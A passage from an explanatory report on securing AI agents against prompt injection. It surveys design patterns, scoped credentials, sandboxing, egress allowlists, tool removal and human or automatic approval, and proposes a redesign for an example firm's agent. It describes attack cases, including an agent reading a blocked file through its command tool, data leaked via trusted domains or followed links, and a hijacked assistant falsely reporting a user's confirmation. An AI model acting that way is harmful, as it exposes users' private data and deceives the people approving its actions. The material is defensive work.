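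False statements are another exception. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that an injection can do real harm only by sending private data to an unauthorised place or by triggering an action beyond the agent's permissions. This seems too narrow, because a false summary could persuade an employee to pay the wrong supplier without doing either. Meta excludes misinformation from its rule because it considers it a less serious result of prompt injection. That may be true for a casual chatbot, but not for a digest that managers act on.

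Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't fit background processes well, because asking a person for approval can be disruptive or ineffective there. Feed pipelines are background processes, so their operators have to rely more on controls that don't need a person.

### Readers without tools

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that enforce this to different degrees by limiting the tasks the agent can do.

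| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each item, and software checks and combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own item |
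| Dual LLM | A model with tools passes around a quarantined reader's output without seeing it | Corrupt that output |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined readers, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

A quarantined reader, which the map-reduce and dual LLM patterns both use, can be very simple. In *L3M* (2026), an agent triages bug reports that anyone can write, without reading them. A program gives each report to a fresh model that has no project files or network access, and asks whether the report describes a regression (something that used to work and no longer does) in one part of the software. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout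 as "unclear". Even if a hostile report takes full control of the reader, it can only affect which of these three answers the program records.

The agent also loses almost everything that makes a bug report useful, such as the steps that led to the fault. Someone has to think of every question in advance, and each report needs another run of a model. If reports marked "unclear" go to a person, an attacker can waste staff time by sending reports that the reader can't classify.

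Protection weakens when the quarantined model returns free text. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an email assistant, this model drafts a reply that the main model never receives. The draft can still contain private data that the quarantined model was given, or an injection aimed at the recipient's assistant. The quarantined model should therefore have access only to the item it is working on, not the rest of the inbox.

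Dividing the work between several agents doesn't automatically make a system safer. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes a hospital system in which one agent originally handled patient, hospital and X-ray data together. In the new version, the agent that looks for similar X-rays can't see patients' personal details, so an injection there can't reveal them. But if the agent that directs the work kept its access to outside services, an attacker could still retrieve patient data through that agent.

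### Credentials for one job

Many agents use one permanent login with a staff member's rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing such logins with credentials that are limited to the data and operations the job needs and expire when it ends. If the morning agent's run took ten minutes, a stolen credential would work for less than 1 percent of the day. If Cline's npm token had expired after each night's build, it would probably have been useless by 17 February.

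Credential expiry does not stop an injection that acts during the run, while the agent's credentials are still valid. Narrow rights protect better in that case. Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a record or changing a supplier's bank details, but, as Supabase warned, it does not prevent the agent from leaking what it reads.

The six agencies advise checking an agent's permissions every time it makes a request. In their scenario, an agent that handles support tickets checks its permissions only when it starts. After an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, the agent keeps using the old approval to reach account functions, and the attacker moves from there to billing and refunds.

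These controls add little overhead while the agent runs, but somebody has to work out which rights each job needs and update them when the job changes. Some services don't offer narrow enough credentials, as Cline found with its extension registries. An operator can then limit the loss in other ways, such as giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, as Willison suggests in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

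### Isolated execution

An agent that can run programs needs a sandbox that separates them from the rest of the machine. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate Docker container, a common kind of lightweight isolation. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users have to turn this on, and that OpenClaw's documentation says it isn't a perfect barrier. A program called nono uses the operating system's kernel to block access to sensitive files, and it keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The model can't override these limits, but nono is better suited to agents on developers' own machines than to long-running remote agents.

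Blocking one tool is much weaker than isolating the whole machine. Google's coding product, Antigravity, blocked its file-reading tools from opening certain private files. In a test by PromptArmor, Gemini read one of those files with the command tool instead. This worked because the file was still on the machine and the block didn't cover every way of reading it. A sandbox for untrusted work should therefore contain no secrets.

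An agent also shouldn't share storage with more privileged jobs, as Cline's triage agent did, although giving each job a fresh copy of its files takes longer. The six agencies add that an agent should have no write access to its logs, so that an attacker who takes control of it can't erase the evidence.

A sandbox can still leak data through its output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that runs code to analyse a company's database. Isolating this code doesn't make the agent less useful, but the charts and answers it produces may contain confidential figures. A sandbox can also be faulty, like the one in Copilot that was supposed to block all network traffic.

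### Lists of permitted destinations

An egress allowlist permits network requests only to approved destinations. It can stop an agent from sending data straight to an attacker's server, but a trusted domain can easily pass data on, as the email and web form cases showed. More examples have appeared since EchoLeak. According to Willison, Antigravity's default list included a public service that records incoming requests for whoever set up the recording. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could reach Anthropic's own API, where an attacker with an account could receive a victim's files.

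A stricter rule limits the agent to specific web addresses instead of domains. Claude's chat product could open only an exact address that the user had typed or a search had returned, so the model could not put private data into an address it made up. But Anthropic made an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could collect private facts, including the user's name, home city and employer, from which of its links Claude followed. Anthropic removed the exception.

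OpenAI offers a more drastic option for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that ordinary software disables certain tools, so an injected instruction can't make the model turn them back on. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up, including Deep Research, agent mode and most images from the web. Search results may also be out of date.

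The mode doesn't stop an injection from making an answer wrong, and it doesn't change network access in Codex. OpenAI also warns that connected apps may still leak data, and it advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result.

Willison approves of the design, but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against someone determined to steal data. The design wouldn't suit an unattended agent, because it disables agent mode. The firm could get a similar benefit by having ordinary software download the feeds first, then running the model without network access.

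### Fixed recipients and missing tools

The morning agent's digest always goes to the same people, so the model doesn't need to choose a recipient. Ordinary software can read the staff list from a settings file and send the finished text, which leaves no address field for an injected instruction to change.

This control takes little effort, but it works only when the recipients are known in advance. The digest must also not load outside images, because such images leaked data from Copilot Cowork's messages. Messages to a fixed list of colleagues can still be harmful. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that an attacker might want an assistant to ask a co-worker to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert.

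Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a server that combines several of these limits. It connects an AI assistant to a Proton email account, and its owner can choose among three settings. "Readonly" provides no tools that change mail or files. "Organise" lets the assistant file, label and draft messages, but leaves out the five tools that send them. "Full" provides every tool.

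Considus removes the tools because a model can refuse to use a tool and later use it anyway. An assistant that has a send tool and instructions not to use it may still send a message in response to a persuasive email. This can't happen if the server never provides the tool, but users then have to send the drafts themselves.

In the full setting, the server also records where each address first appeared. It allows mail to addresses from a message's header fields, such as the sender's, but blocks mail to addresses that appeared only in body text or an attachment. The owner can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't access. This stops an email from getting the assistant to send mail to an unknown address in its text. But the address of a stranger who writes to the user also appears in the header, so the rule allows replies to attackers as well as to customers.

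The server also requires the user's confirmation before sending, a step that Considus admits is "a speed bump and not a wall". The assistant itself reports the confirmation, so a hijacked assistant could report one falsely.

This is the maker's own account, and it includes no attack test. But anyone who installs the server can easily check the claim about missing tools by looking at the list of tools it gives the assistant. The claim no longer holds if the user connects another tool that can send mail.

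### Human approval

Approval requests let a person stop any action the agent shouldn't take, but in practice people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accepted 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment and might have been more careful with their own files. But this does not easily explain the decline during the session, because the environment was the same throughout.

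Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read it. An operator could therefore ask for one decision about a whole job instead of twenty about its steps. The person approving also needs to see the real recipient, amount or file. Ordinary software should copy these details from the tool call, because a hijacked agent might describe the action falsely.

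The six agencies add that designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. These actions include network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from a gate, which blocks it. An approval request is not a gate if the pipeline continues after an hour without an answer.

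Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, an automatic reviewer in which a classifier checks each action. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9 percent of the attempts without it, and the attacks had been prepared against an older model. The benefit of an automatic reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent of the time with Codex's own reviewer.

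Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Willison agrees auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent evidence. He also doubts that any such reviewer could recognise a harmful software package when installing it looks like a normal part of the job.

Automatic review suits unattended work better than human approval does, but the reviewer is also a model and can make mistakes. Auto mode asks for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. During an unattended run nobody is there to answer, so the safe response is to stop the run and leave a message.

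### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice on agents is the six agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and separating the roles of agents that read and agents that act. They advise giving agents little access at first and more only after evaluation. They also say that an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person, and that the operator should be able to undo its actions.

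Some of the advice is less convincing. For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but if all of them read the same hostile text, they may all make the same mistake. The agencies also list dozens of measures without showing how much each one helps. They acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably, so a firm can follow every recommendation and still not know how safe its agent is.

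The guidance refers readers to several more general documents. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, sets out how organisations should identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, but it was written before agents were common. NIST's older work on "zero trust" applies more directly. It recommends checking each access request instead of trusting everything inside the company's network.

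ETSI, a European standards organisation, set out baseline security requirements for AI in its technical specification TS 104 223, and later in a European standard, EN 304 223. One requirement is to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has a top ten for agentic applications. The first three risks, in order, are hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. A firm can use the list to look for problems, but not to certify that an agent is safe.

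None of these documents is legally binding by itself. The joint guidance describes itself as general material, not legal advice, and NIST's framework is voluntary. ETSI's requirements use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that claim to meet the standard. A law, regulator or customer's contract can make any of these documents compulsory. Data protection law also applies to the firm with the morning agent, whether a person or an agent leaks its customers' details.

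### The morning agent, redesigned

The firm could rebuild its agent so that no model both reads strangers' text and has tools. Ordinary software would do the collecting, filing and sending.

| Stage | New design | Useful functions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software reads the feeds, one mailbox and the ticket queue with read-only credentials that expire after the run | Following a story to other websites or looking for a second source |
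| Conversion | Software removes text that a browser would hide, sets attachments aside and records each item's source | Information in attachments and some genuine hidden text |
| Storage and retrieval | Software saves ticket numbers and categories, and retrieves only the same customer's earlier tickets. The model saves no notes | Learned preferences and comparisons with other customers' cases |
| Summary | A fresh quarantined reader, in a sandbox without network access, handles each item and returns a category, an urgency and a short description | A connected account of the night's events, with links and pictures |
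| Action | Software opens a limited number of tickets from fixed templates and sends the digest to a fixed staff list | Replies to customers, detailed tickets and help with unexpected problems |
| Anything else | An employee decides after arriving at work | Work finished before the office opens |

The web team would still hear about a broken login page before the day starts, because a monitoring alert or a customer's report could produce a standard ticket. Staff would still get a digest of the night's messages, with each description in plain text under its source's name. The software should also remove web addresses, because many mail programs turn them into clickable links.

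A hostile email couldn't make the agent read another customer's message, send mail or change a stored note. It could still make the agent open an unnecessary ticket or tell staff that a supplier had gone bankrupt, and an employee might believe it.

Strictly speaking, the firm would no longer have an agent, because no model would call a tool. The biggest loss would be the ability to handle requests that nobody anticipated. If a message showed that a customer's parcel was going to the wrong city, the old agent might have checked the order and written to the courier. The new system would mark the message as an urgent delivery problem and leave it for an employee.

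The firm could recover some of this with a separate assistant that works on one ticket at a time, has only that customer's rights and saves its reply as a draft. It would take more work to build, and an employee would still have to read each draft. The employee might find it simpler to answer three urgent tickets a morning without an agent.
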